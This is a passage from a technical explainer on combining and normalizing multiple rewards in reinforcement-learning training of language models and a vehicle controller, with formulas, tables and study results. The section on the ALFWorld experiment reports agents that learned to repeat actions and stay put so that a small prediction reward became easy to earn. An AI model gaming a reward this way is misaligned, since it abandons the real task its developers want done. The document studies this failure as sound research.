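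Group statistics also change how much a single requirement counts on different prompts. Suppose an image passes each question independently with 80% probability. The checklist fraction then has a standard deviation of 0.126 with 10 questions and 0.058 with 47. Passing one more question raises the group z-score by 0.79 on the short list and 0.36 on the long one. With a single batch divisor of 0.1, these gains would be 1.0 and 0.21, so each requirement would count much less on long, detailed prompts.

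Batch statistics are more practical when groups are small, and they let a reward count for more on prompts where the responses really differ. Their drawback is that they include between-prompt variance, which a developer can remove by subtracting each prompt's mean from its scores before measuring one standard deviation across the batch. In the variance example, this gives divisors of 0.87 and 1.91, and the two rewards then have equal influence on average. The same correction works for frozen statistics if the starting model answers each prompt several times.

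*ReCal* (Yu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses both group and wider statistics to train a model that decides which other language model should answer a question. It z-scores each reward within the group and takes a weighted sum. It then multiplies the sum by the standard deviation of the group's raw total relative to the batch average, within limits, so that questions with more varied outcomes count for more. Finally, it z-scores the advantages separately for each dataset.

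The multiplier brings back some of the scale problem, because the reward with the largest raw spread mostly determines which questions count most. *ReCal* answered 48.1% of questions correctly on average over seven datasets, compared with 41.4% for an earlier router trained with reinforcement learning. But Yu and colleagues also changed the rewards, so the gain can't be attributed to normalization alone.

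## Rewards that barely vary: when normalizing amplifies noise

As the model improves at earning a reward, the reward's spread usually shrinks, but z-scoring within each group keeps its influence constant. If a fraction $p$ of the responses to a prompt pass a check, the pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Z-scoring therefore multiplies differences between raw scores by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 4.6 at 95% and 10 at 99%. In a group of 16 with one failure, the failed response gets −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26.

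Group size limits this effect for pass-or-fail rewards. The smallest nonzero standard deviation occurs when one response in a group of $G$ scores differently from the rest, so the multiplier is at most $G/\sqrt{G-1}$. That is 2 for groups of two, 2.3 for groups of four and 4.1 for groups of 16. Continuous rewards have no such limit. If the scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.001, z-scoring multiplies their differences by 1,000.

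Amplifying rare failures can be useful. In GDPO, it kept enforcing a length limit that the model seldom broke. But a checker's mistakes do not become rarer as the model improves. Suppose a checker catches every bad response and also rejects 4% of the good ones. If half of the responses are bad, about 4% of its rejections are mistakes, but if only 1% are bad, about 80% are. Z-scoring multiplies real differences and errors by the same number, so it does not make this reward less reliable. But it does prevent the reward from losing influence to other rewards as its rejections become less reliable.

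### A tiny reward that took over training

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language models to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The title refers to a puzzle in theories of the mind about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise would not simply stay in a dark room, where nothing happens.

The model made four attempts at each task, with up to 50 steps per attempt. Success earned 10 points, and each invalid action lost 0.1 points. At every step the model also predicted what it would observe next, such as its location, and a program checked the prediction. The prediction reward was 0.1 times the change in accuracy since the previous step. Over a whole attempt these changes add up to at most 0.1 points, a hundredth of the reward for success.

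Wang z-scored the sum of the rewards. If every attempt at a task fails and the penalties are equal, only the prediction reward varies, so z-scoring cancels its coefficient. The length weight cancels in the same way in GRPO when every answer to a mathematics problem is wrong. The table shows the prediction coefficient cancelling for four attempts whose prediction accuracy changed by a total of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

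| Outcome | Coefficient | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All four fail | 0.1 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| All four fail | 0.01 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| The fourth succeeds | 0.1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.57, 1.73 |

One success makes the prediction reward almost irrelevant. Without any successes, it determines the whole update.

The software made the advantages even larger because it pooled up to 200 individual steps from all four attempts and z-scored each step's reward. A rare outlier in a pool of that size can have a z-score of about 14. In groups where every attempt failed, Wang measured advantages of about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2 with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. All three models ended with success rates of 1% or less.

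The next table gives success rates over 140 test games for Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward, three runs | 42.9%, 40.7%, 48.6% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward, two runs | 0.7%, 0.0% |
| Prediction reward, groups with no success dropped | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward z-scored separately and capped, two runs | 27.9%, 32.1% |
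| Prediction reward, centering without division | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, centering without division | 57.9% |

The collapsed models had learned to make their surroundings predictable. A smaller model that collapsed in the same way repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy model, and visited 1.25 locations per attempt instead of 4.6. When a collapsing model fails more often, more groups contain no success, so the prediction reward determines more of the updates. Removing the division after one model had collapsed did not make it recover, because none of its attempts succeeded and the success reward gave it nothing to learn from.

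Wang also replaced the prediction scores with random numbers that had the same variance. The success rate averaged 23.4% over the last six validation rounds, compared with 49.5% for the matching run without any added reward. This is the most direct evidence in the study that amplified noise does damage, although it comes from one run and each validation round had only 32 games. The model did not collapse completely, presumably because it could not raise the random scores.

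Amplifying a small reward can be harmless. The runs without the prediction reward still had the penalty for invalid actions, and the division amplified it in groups without a success, but those runs trained normally. An agent can avoid invalid actions and still finish the task, whereas the easiest way to predict the next observation is to do nothing new.

### Why the order of operations does not prevent it

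When a developer adds the rewards before normalizing, as Wang did, a small reward dominates only in groups where the other rewards tie. Z-scoring each reward separately amplifies the small reward in every group where it varies, including groups with successes. It also cancels any coefficient applied to the small reward's raw score.

Applying the 0.1 weight to the z-score instead gives the prediction reward's contribution a standard deviation of 0.1 in every group where predictions differ, however slightly. Wang's separately normalized version limited the contribution in roughly this way. It avoided the collapse, but both runs finished below the matching runs without the prediction reward. If the developer z-scored the weighted sum within the group again, the weight would cancel in groups where every other reward ties. GDPO avoids this by doing its final division over the whole batch.

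The type of division mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The model also collapsed under GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that compares individual steps and still divides by a group's standard deviation. It did not collapse under PPO, REINFORCE++ or RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses without dividing. Wang ran each of these four algorithms once with the prediction reward. The model also collapsed on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where success fell from 60.4% to 1.0%. All these comparisons used Qwen3 models and the same kind of prediction reward, so other small rewards may be less dangerous.

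### What RAGEN-2 derives and measures

Low variance can cause trouble even with a single reward, because different prompts and the regularization terms all influence the same model updates. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose reasoning remained varied but came to depend less and less on the task. They attribute this to prompts where all attempts earn nearly the same reward. On those prompts, the reward provides little training signal, while the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output continue to change the model regardless of the task.

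Let $g(x)$ be the expected gradient from the reward on prompt $x$, and let $s$ be the gradient of a response's log-probability. If the advantage is the reward minus its mean, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|g(x)\|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}$$

So the useful part of the gradient has to shrink as the reward variance shrinks. *RAGEN-2* then assumes that the reward contains random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ and derives a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a gradient estimated from $G$ responses:

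$$\mathrm{SNR}(x)\le\sqrt G\;\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}$$

This limit is loose because the variance in the numerator includes the noise. The fraction is therefore never below 1, and the limit is never below $\sqrt G$, even for a reward that is entirely noise. The same proof works with only the real differences between responses in the numerator, which gives a tighter limit of $\sqrt G\,\sigma_{\text{signal}}/\sigma_{\text{noise}}$. With 16 responses, $\sigma_{\text{signal}} = 0.1$ and $\sigma_{\text{noise}} = 0.5$, the published limit is 4.1 and the tighter one is 0.8.

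Both limits apply to an advantage that is centered but not divided by the group's standard deviation. Dividing leaves the ratio unchanged but makes updates from low-variance prompts as large as those from prompts where the responses really differ.

To measure the effect, RAGEN-2 sorted prompts into six buckets by reward variance. The gradient from the reward grew with the variance, while the gradient from the regularization terms was about the same in every bucket. For the lowest bucket, the figure's caption reports substantial reward gradients with almost no useful signal, but the main text reports that these gradients nearly vanish.

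A training experiment gives clearer evidence. The team divided prompts for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate model on each. The success rate was 21.1% for the model trained on the highest-variance quarter, 19.5% for the second, 10.7% for the third and 11.0% for the lowest. Reward variance was 4.4 to 5.6 in the highest quarter and at most 0.2 in the two lowest.

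The team's remedy is to rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. With GRPO, this raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1% but lowered it on FrozenLake, a navigation game, from 70.9% to 67.9%. Averaged over four tasks, the gain was 2.4 percentage points with GRPO, 0.8 with Dr. GRPO and 6.9 with PPO. If GRPO's division by the standard deviation were the main cause of the problem, PPO should have benefited less than GRPO, so these results support filtering but don't show that the division made it necessary.

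Filtering by variance also doesn't separate useful variation from chance. When the team made movement in FrozenLake more random, the filter kept its advantage up to 50% randomness but lost it at 80% and above, where luck produced much of the variation the filter selected for.

### Lowering the weight of a nearly mastered reward

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, propose a method called SA-MRPO that z-scores each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then reduces its weight as its average approaches the maximum. With $\bar r_k$ for the average of reward $k$ over the batch, the weight becomes

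$$\tilde w_k=w_k(1-s_k)^\gamma,\qquad s_k=\frac{\bar r_k-r_{k,\min}}{r_{k,\max}-r_{k,\min}}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ controls the strength of the reduction, and $\gamma=0$ gives GDPO. For a pass-or-fail reward with the same success rate $p$ on every prompt, the coefficient on the raw score is

$$\frac{w(1-p)^\gamma}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\frac{w(1-p)^{\gamma-1/2}}{\sqrt p}$$

An exponent of 0.5 therefore exactly cancels the growth in the coefficient that small variance causes near full marks. With a smaller exponent, the coefficient still grows, but more slowly. With a larger one, it shrinks towards zero.

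| Success rate | $\gamma=0$ (GDPO) | $\gamma=0.25$ | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=0.75$ | $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.68 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 4.59 | 2.17 | 1.03 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 10.05 | 3.18 | 1.01 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The reduction can change whether training makes a response more or less likely. For example, in a group of 16 answers where half are correct, one correct answer may be the only one to exceed a length limit. Its z-scores are +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length. Their sum is negative, so GDPO makes the answer less likely. If the batch averages are 50% for correctness and 95% for length, any $\gamma$ above $\ln 3.87/\ln 10\approx0.59$ makes the sum positive.

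In the main comparison with GDPO, the SA-MRPO team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for brevity. The length reward was 1 up to 1,024 tokens and fell to 0 at 2,048. Accuracy is the average over four benchmarks, from two training runs for SA-MRPO and three for each other trained model. SAW is an earlier method that weights each reward by its spread relative to its mean.

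| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.75$ | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO was 7.3 points more accurate than GDPO, but its answers were 76% longer. GDPO raised the length reward to 0.997 out of 1, while SA-MRPO reached only 0.923 but scored higher on correctness. SA-MRPO is designed to make this tradeoff, though a developer could make a similar one by giving length a lower fixed weight. At SA-MRPO's final averages, its formula gives length about a quarter of the weight of correctness. The team did not run GDPO with a fixed length weight of 0.25, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on adjusting the weight during training.

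The gains were smaller in other settings. On five mathematics benchmarks with three combinations of model and rewards, SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of 15 comparisons but exceeded the length limit more often in 10. On code, it passed 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points more test cases than GDPO on three benchmarks and fewer on a fourth. Each of these mathematics results came from a single training run.

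The team also tested noise directly by setting the length reward to zero for a fixed, arbitrary set of responses. With 10% of responses zeroed, GDPO lost 0.2 points of correctness relative to a clean run. With 30% zeroed, it lost 5.9 points, more than half of what training had gained, while SA-MRPO with $\gamma=0.75$ lost 2.1. These are also single runs. The formula offers only limited protection against this kind of noise, because wrongly zeroed rewards lower the average and so make the reward appear to have more room to improve. If every response deserved full marks for length, zeroing 10% of the rewards would give a weight of 0.18 at $\gamma=0.75$, and zeroing 30% would raise it to 0.41.

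### What the remedies do to the weights

The table compares the remedies for a pass-or-fail reward whose success rate rises from 50% to 95% while the correctness reward's success rate stays at 50%. The two rewards are uncorrelated, each has a stated weight of 1, and the groups are large.

| Method | Coefficient at 50% | Coefficient at 95% | Share of influence at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate z-scoring within groups | 2.0 | 4.6 | 50% |
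| The same, skipping groups without variation | 2.0 | 4.6 | 50% |
| The same, with a floor of 0.4 under the standard deviation | 2.0 | 2.5 | 23% |
| Statistics frozen at the start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 16% |
| Centering without division | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16% |
| Saturation weights, $\gamma=0.75$ | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3% |

A **floor** replaces the divisor with a fixed minimum whenever the standard deviation falls below it. The coefficient then cannot exceed the weight divided by the floor, and the reward loses influence as its spread shrinks further. In the ALFWorld example with four attempts, a floor of 1 on the total reward's standard deviation would leave the group with a success unchanged and shrink the largest advantages in the other group from ±1.34 to ±0.03. GRPO implementations usually add a tiny constant to the divisor, but only to prevent division by zero. Wang used the default of one millionth, which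 is less than 1/20,000 of the other group's spread, and did not test a larger value.

The floor on the standard deviation has to suit each reward's units. With 16 responses, a pass-or-fail reward that varies at all has a standard deviation of at least 0.24, so a floor below that has no effect. For a Bradley-Terry score, the floor can be based on how often annotators would pick the higher-scoring response. With a gap of 0.1, they would pick it only 52.5% of the time, so the difference is hardly worth scaling up.

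**Skipping groups** in which all total rewards are equal does not change the coefficients, since the advantages in those groups are already zero. It mainly prevents updates on those groups that would come only from regularization terms. It would not have prevented the collapse in ALFWorld, because the prediction reward kept the totals from being equal. Wang had to drop every group with no success on the *main* reward, which removed 23 to 77% of the samples at each step. This sets all the coefficients to zero on tasks the model cannot yet do, so the model also loses anything it could have learned from a secondary reward on those tasks.

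Frozen statistics keep the coefficient constant, but they don't help if the reward already barely varied when the developer measured it. A check with a 99% pass rate at the start keeps a coefficient of 10 throughout training. Frozen statistics also don't protect against noise if the algorithm z-scores the total again within each group. Xu's team at Alibaba passed its normalized total to GRPO, which does this, so a minor reward could still determine the whole update in any group where the other rewards tied.

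**Centering without division** keeps the stated weights as the coefficients, and it worked best in Wang's experiments with the prediction reward. But it leaves the rewards on their original scales and gives less weight to prompts with little variation, even when that variation is informative, as with the format reward in NVIDIA's tool-calling runs. In *RAGEN-2*, Dr. GRPO scored 23.2% on FrozenLake and GRPO scored 70.9%, but their scores on each of the other three tasks were within a percentage point of each other.

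Dividing each centered reward by a single within-prompt spread computed over the whole batch avoids part of this trade-off, because a few prompts with tiny reward differences still have little influence. A reward that the model has nearly mastered on every prompt would still gain weight, so this approach may also need a minimum value for the spread.

Saturation weights depend on the average score, so they need a known minimum and maximum, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. They also reduce a reward's weight equally for every prompt in the batch. If the model passes a safety check 99% of the time overall but only half the time on one type of request, $\gamma=0.75$ cuts the safety weight to 3% on those requests too, even though the differences in reward there are meaningful. To keep a requirement strict after the model has mostly learned it, a developer would have to exempt that reward from the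 reduction or set a minimum weight.

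## Costs already on a common scale: when normalizing changes the stated preference

Floors and saturation weights deliberately change the coefficient on a raw score, but normalizing each reward separately changes it as a side effect. This matters most when the stated weights already expressed a meaningful trade-off. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) study such a case in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*. They add the weighted costs and then normalize the total, whereas MO-GRPO normalizes each reward first to give them all equal influence.

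Their system is a controller for a heavy-duty hybrid vehicle, not a language model. At each step, it decides whether to run the engine, at what power, and how much ammonia to add to the exhaust treatment. The six costs are fuel, battery aging, catalyst aging, tailpipe nitrogen oxides, escaped ammonia, and the catalyst's deviation from a target state. The team divides each cost by a fixed reference constant for the vehicle, so every cost lies between 0 and 1 at each step. The battery must also end the trip at 55% charge, give or take 0.2 percentage points.

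The controller is a single network that takes six weights as input and has to follow whatever weights it gets. During training, 48 runs over the same route with the same weights form a group, and the algorithm compares them as GRPO compares answers to a prompt. The result about weights depends only on group means and standard deviations, so the same algebra applies to drives and answers. However, the team normalizes the remaining cost separately at each of several thousand steps, while a language model's answer often has a single total reward.

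### What each order keeps

Let $C_{ij}$ be cost $i$ in run $j$, $\bar C_i$ its group mean and $s_i$ its spread in the group. Leaving out the battery constraint, sum-then-normalize gives

$$A_j=-\frac{1}{s_{\text{total}}}\sum_i w_i\,(C_{ij}-\bar C_i)$$

All six costs share one divisor, so the ratios between the weights stay as the user set them. Normalize-then-sum gives each cost its own divisor:

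$$A_j=-\sum_i\frac{w_i}{s_i}(C_{ij}-\bar C_i)=-\Big(\sum_k\frac{w_k}{s_k}\Big)\sum_i\tilde w_i\,(C_{ij}-\bar C_i),\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i/s_i}{\sum_k w_k/s_k}$$

By Proposition 1, training optimizes for the preference $\tilde w$ instead of $w$. The team z-scored the sum again when it tested this order, but this does not restore $w$ because it multiplies all the terms by the same number.

Normalizing two equally weighted costs with spreads of 4 and 1 changes their effective weights to 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose one unit of the first cost is 10 grams of diesel and one unit of the second is 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides. Equal weights then mean that the operator will burn up to 100 grams of diesel to avoid one gram of nitrogen oxides. Under normalize-then-sum, the controller learns to burn up to 400. If the fuel spread falls to 2 during training, the effective weights become 0.33 and 0.67 and the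 limit drops to 200, although the operator has not changed the stated weights.

Corollary 1 limits the distortion. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest spread among the costs with nonzero weight, then

$$\frac{w_i}{\kappa}\le\tilde w_i\le\kappa\,w_i$$

With the same spreads of 4 and 1, normalizing multiplies the weight on the second cost by a factor that approaches four as the weight gets smaller. A weight of 0.01, for example, becomes 0.039. The preference stays the same only if all the costs with nonzero weight have equal spreads. If all six spreads differ, only preferences that put all the weight on one cost stay the same, since that weight is 1 before and after.

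*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), by the same team, introduced the floor on the divisors in these formulas. The floor is proportional to the average size of the remaining cost, so it suits quantities with a real zero. But adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score would change the floor.

Summing the scores before normalizing preserves their relative weights only within a group. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which also changes how much each prompt counts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the expected update therefore generally differs from the gradient of the original objective.

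### The powertrain experiments

The team trained the controller ten times and tested each version with 32 sets of weights on six driving cycles. The table shows how many of the 32 solutions ended with the battery in the required range, averaged over the ten runs. The comparison method is a version of PPO with a learned value network and the same treatment of the battery constraint.

| Driving cycle | Used in training | Group-based method | PPO |
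|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty transient | Yes | 23.2 | 15.9 |
| Highway | Yes | 31.9 | 25.0 |
| Recorded route 1 | Yes | 31.7 | 27.9 |
| Recorded route 2 | Yes | 31.6 | 30.6 |
| Monitoring cycle | No | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| Recorded route 3 | No | 26.7 | 5.1 |

These results support the method as a whole, but they compare two ways of estimating the advantage, so they don't show whether the order of weighting and normalizing matters. They also count solutions that met the battery constraint, which is weak evidence of whether the controller made the requested trade-offs.

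Rownak and colleagues compared the two orders in an ablation with one training run per version. When they normalized each cost before weighting it, the solutions on the validation cycle finished as much as 0.3 percentage points above the permitted charge and varied little with the weights. They consider this consistent with their analysis and say that summing the costs before normalizing is necessary within the design they tested.

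One run is weak evidence for that conclusion. The ablation also started from a version that, unlike the final method, tolerated small misses before raising the penalty on the battery constraint. At equal weights, versions with this tolerance also missed the range, ending between 54.33% and 54.68% on a cycle outside the training set, below the minimum of 54.8%. The paper gives no figures for the six costs under the other order or for their spreads within groups.

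The formula for $\tilde w$ does not by itself explain why the solutions varied so little. For any fixed spreads, each $\tilde w$ corresponds to exactly one $w$, so a user could still reach every trade-off by choosing different weights. The solutions would bunch together only if the spreads were very unequal. If the first cost's spread were 50 times the second's, equal weights would become 0.02 and 0.98, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would become 0.15 and 0.85. The team also suspects a change in the balance between the costs and the battery penalty. Proposition 1 is true regardless of the ablation, but it is still unclear how much the distortion matters in this vehicle.

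### Which quantity to hold fixed

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, start from the same algebra but recommend the opposite order, normalizing each reward before summing. They show that summing first gives each z-scored reward a weight of $w_i\sigma_i/\sigma_{\text{total}}$ instead of $w_i$. Both results are correct, but Rownak's team defines weights per physical unit and Girgis's team defines them per standard deviation. Rownak and colleagues acknowledge that each order preserves one property and distorts the other, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that normalizing first does not exactly preserve the original objective.

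Fuel shows why it can be better to keep costs in their physical units. Across the 32 solutions, fuel cost varied by about 1%, catalyst aging by 8 to 13%, and deviation from the catalyst's target state by 10 to 54%. Fuel cost varied so little because the vehicle has to finish with nearly the same charge however it drives. If these three costs had spreads of 1, 10 and 30 in common units, normalizing first would turn equal weights into 0.88, 0.09 and 0.03, putting most of the weight on fuel, the cost that the controller can change least.

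For a similar reason, *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) rejects standardizing each reward term separately, which would erase the terms' relative scale. It instead centers each term's advantage and divides all of them by the standard deviation of their sum over the whole batch. This keeps the ratios between terms and, unlike GRPO's division, does not enlarge the updates from groups with little variation.

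Separately trained reward models usually have no common unit. Joarder and colleagues combined a voting score between 0 and 1 with self-certainty, whose range depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. Nobody who gives both a weight of 0.5 means that one unit of voting score is worth one unit of self-certainty, since self-certainty would change with a different tokenizer. Giving the two rewards equal influence is a defensible default here, and it worked much better in their test. But it is only a default, because it gives an unreliable reward as much influence as a reliable one.

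Bradley-Terry scores are an intermediate case because they do have a unit, the annotators' log-odds. A developer who wants those odds to count equally should keep the coefficients. Weights tuned on raw scores are another intermediate case, because they already set a trade-off between the rewards even if the units were arbitrary. Normalizing each reward separately discards that trade-off unless the developer multiplies each weight by that reward's spread. With the earlier spreads of 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, raw weights of 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to normalized weights of about 0.86 and 0.14 when rescaled to sum to 1.

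Rewards that share a range from 0 to 1 still leave open whether to normalize them. Girgis's team trained a vision-language model to plan driving routes, using as rewards three safety checks and an average of scores for progress, comfort and similar qualities, all between 0 and 1. The table gives the overall driving score on real scenes, where breaking a safety rule sets a scene's score to zero. The overall score was 0.651 before reinforcement learning.

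| How the team set the weights | Summed first | Normalized first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.445 | 0.490 |
| By hand, from the starting model's behavior | 0.463 | 0.623 |
| Learned during training to meet targets | 0.743 | 0.774 |

The hand-set weights put 0.8 on staying within the drivable area, the check the starting model failed most often. Raising this weight from 0.25 to 0.8 increased compliance from 62.5% to 64.3% when the team summed first, and from 66.1% to 76.5% when it normalized first. GRPO's final division may partly explain the difference. When every plan in a group stays within the drivable area, summing first gives the remaining rewards a full-sized update, whereas this team's version of normalizing first keeps their small weights. Dividing by one number for the whole batch, as in the robot study, might bring some of the same benefit without changing the exchange rates, but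 the team did not test that.

The best results came from learned weights. The developer states a target, such as 99% of plans staying within the drivable area, and training raises the weight on that check while the model misses the target. The weight is whatever meets the target, so there is no stated exchange rate for normalizing to change. Rownak's team handles the battery constraint in much the same way, but a user sets the weights on the six costs directly, and normalizing the costs first would alter those weights.

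Girgis's team found a similar pattern when it trained language models on school mathematics with targets for correctness and format, and a reward for brevity. Normalizing these before combining them raised correctness from 64.0% to 71.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 75.1% to 80.2% for the 3-billion model and from 73.1% to 88.7% for the 7-billion model. But the largest model's answers also became more than twice as long.

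### Sweeping weights to trace a trade-off curve

Developers often train a model at several weights and plot the results to see how much of one quality they must give up to gain more of another. When the raw scores are in unrelated units, evenly spaced weights can waste most of the runs. The table uses spreads of 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness and assumes the two are uncorrelated.

| Stated weight on helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
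|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness's share of influence, raw scores | 16% | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Helpfulness's share, each normalized first | 1% | 6% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 99% |

On raw scores, every weight from 0.5 upwards gives nearly the same training signal. A developer might wrongly conclude that the two qualities hardly conflict, because the sweep didn't include the weights where they do.

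Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, prove a related result for choosing among a fixed set of candidate continuations while a model writes. Each candidate on the convex part of the trade-off curve has some set of weights that selects it, with or without normalization, but normalizing changes which weights those are. They add that evenly spaced weights cover the curve evenly only after normalization, but normalization does not guarantee even coverage, which also depends on the curve's shape. If the curve is a straight line, almost every set of weights selects one of its two ends.

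The three scorers had typical spreads of 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. At equal weights, honesty would account for less than 2% of the combined score's variance if the scores were uncorrelated. Removing normalization lowered the judged honesty of the answers from 0.660 to 0.414 and barely changed safety. But the test also removed normalization from a later step, which made the weighted scores almost irrelevant to the final choice, so unequal spreads explain only part of the drop. The correlation between the requested weight and the quality achieved was 0.21 with normalization and −0.01 without it, but neither figure is reliable because the test used only seven sets of weights.

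In training, unlike in choosing among fixed candidates, the spreads depend on the weights. Suppose two rewards both have a spread of 1 at equal weights. Raising the first weight to 0.6 helps the model master the first reward, and that reward's spread falls to 0.5. Under normalize-then-sum, the first reward's effective weight then jumps from 0.50 to 0.75, so the sweep skips the trade-offs in between. Using the same frozen statistics in every run prevents this jump.

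Summing first can also produce jumps. In a small grid world, Girgis's team varied the penalty weight for stepping on lava from 0 to 1. When the team summed first, a weight of 0.01 was enough to bring lava visits close to their minimum, whereas when it normalized first, visits declined gradually as the weight rose. The early drop is not necessarily an error, because any positive weight should eliminate lava visits if the agent can walk around the lava without losing reward. But the agents trained by summing first also reached the goal less often, which suggests that the tiny penalty had more effect than its weight warranted.

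A curve is easier to interpret if its axes show measured outcomes, such as judged helpfulness and harmlessness, and the stated weights are used only as labels. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), two ways of putting rewards on a common scale gave similar curves for helpfulness against harmlessness and for helpfulness against humor, averaged over five runs. To make a point on such a curve reproducible after separate normalization, the developer needs to report both the weight and each reward's within-prompt spread near the end of training, so that a reader can calculate $\tilde w$.

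## Ranks and quantiles: keeping the order and discarding the distances

Z-scoring keeps the relative distances between responses on each reward, whether a developer normalizes the rewards before or after adding them. A response that scores far above the rest still does after z-scoring. Rank and quantile transforms keep only the order of the responses.

### Turning scores into positions

A within-prompt rank is a response's position among the $G$ responses that the model sampled for the same prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is the fraction of the other responses that this one beats. A quantile against a reference model uses a different comparison group, usually responses from the starting model $\pi_0$. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, define it for a single reward as

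$$q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big]$$

Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change the output of either transform, even if the function differs from prompt to prompt. Both transforms therefore remove the arbitrary offset $c(x)$. They also remove the scale, so an overconfident reward model gives the same ranks as a well-calibrated one.

If no two responses tie, the quantiles of the starting model's responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because by definition 30% of them lie below 0.3 and 80% below 0.8. Their standard deviation is therefore $1/\sqrt{12}\approx0.29$ for every reward. Since all rewards start training with the same spread within each prompt, two uncorrelated rewards with equal weights have equal influence, as they do after z-scoring within each prompt.

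As the model improves, ranks keep a reward's influence constant, as group z-scores do, because four untied responses always get the ranks 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Quantiles measured against the starting model instead cluster near 1. If scores are normally distributed and training raises helpfulness by two of its original standard deviations without changing its raw spread, the spread of the helpfulness quantiles falls from 0.29 to 0.13. If harmlessness has not moved, helpfulness then has only 17% of the influence. In practice, the developer estimates quantiles from a finite sample, so every response that scores above the whole sample gets exactly 1.

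### Where a raw point counts most

The slope of the quantile with respect to the raw score is the density of the reference scores at that point, which I write as $f_i$ for reward $i$. The coefficient for small changes in the raw score is therefore

$$w_i\,\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial r_i}=w_i\,f_i(r_i\mid x)$$

A small gain in raw score raises a response's rank most where scores are crowded, because it moves the response past more of the others. If scores are normally distributed, a small gain at the median raises the rank 7.4 times as much as the same gain two standard deviations away in either direction.

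With the earlier spreads of 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, the densities at the two medians are 0.20 and 0.80. One raw point of harmlessness therefore offsets four points of helpfulness there, as it does with z-scoring. But for a response two standard deviations above the median on helpfulness and average on harmlessness, a small gain in harmlessness offsets a loss in helpfulness about 30 times as large.

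A quantile levels off at both ends, while the log-sigmoid levels off only at the top. Preference as Reward, a method proposed by Fu and colleagues, also levels off at both ends. It averages the logistic function of the score differences over several reference answers, which gives a smoothed version of this quantile.

### One group, four choices

Suppose a model writes four responses to a prompt, and the response with the highest helpfulness has the lowest harmlessness.

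| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Raw sum | Sum of z-scores | Sum of ranks (4 is best) | Sum after min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 0 | **9.0** | 0.39 | 5 | **1.00** |
| B | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | −1.00 | 5 | 0.36 |
| C | 1.1 | 2 | 3.1 | −0.13 | 5 | 0.68 |
| D | 1.0 | 3 | 4.0 | **0.74** | 5 | **1.00** |

A has the highest raw sum, and D has the highest sum of z-scores. All four responses tie when their ranks are summed, because the two rewards put them in opposite orders, so GRPO would learn nothing from this group. Min-max scaling ties A and D whatever the distances between scores, because each is best on one reward and worst on the other.

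The right answer depends on whether A's helpfulness score of 9.0 is accurate. If both scores are well-fitted Bradley-Terry scores, annotators would find A more helpful than D at odds of about 3,000 to 1, and D more harmless than A at odds of 20 to 1. Perhaps A answers the question and the others refuse in slightly different words. Ranks discard this difference, because they treat the 7.8-point step from B to A the same as the 0.1-point step from C to B.

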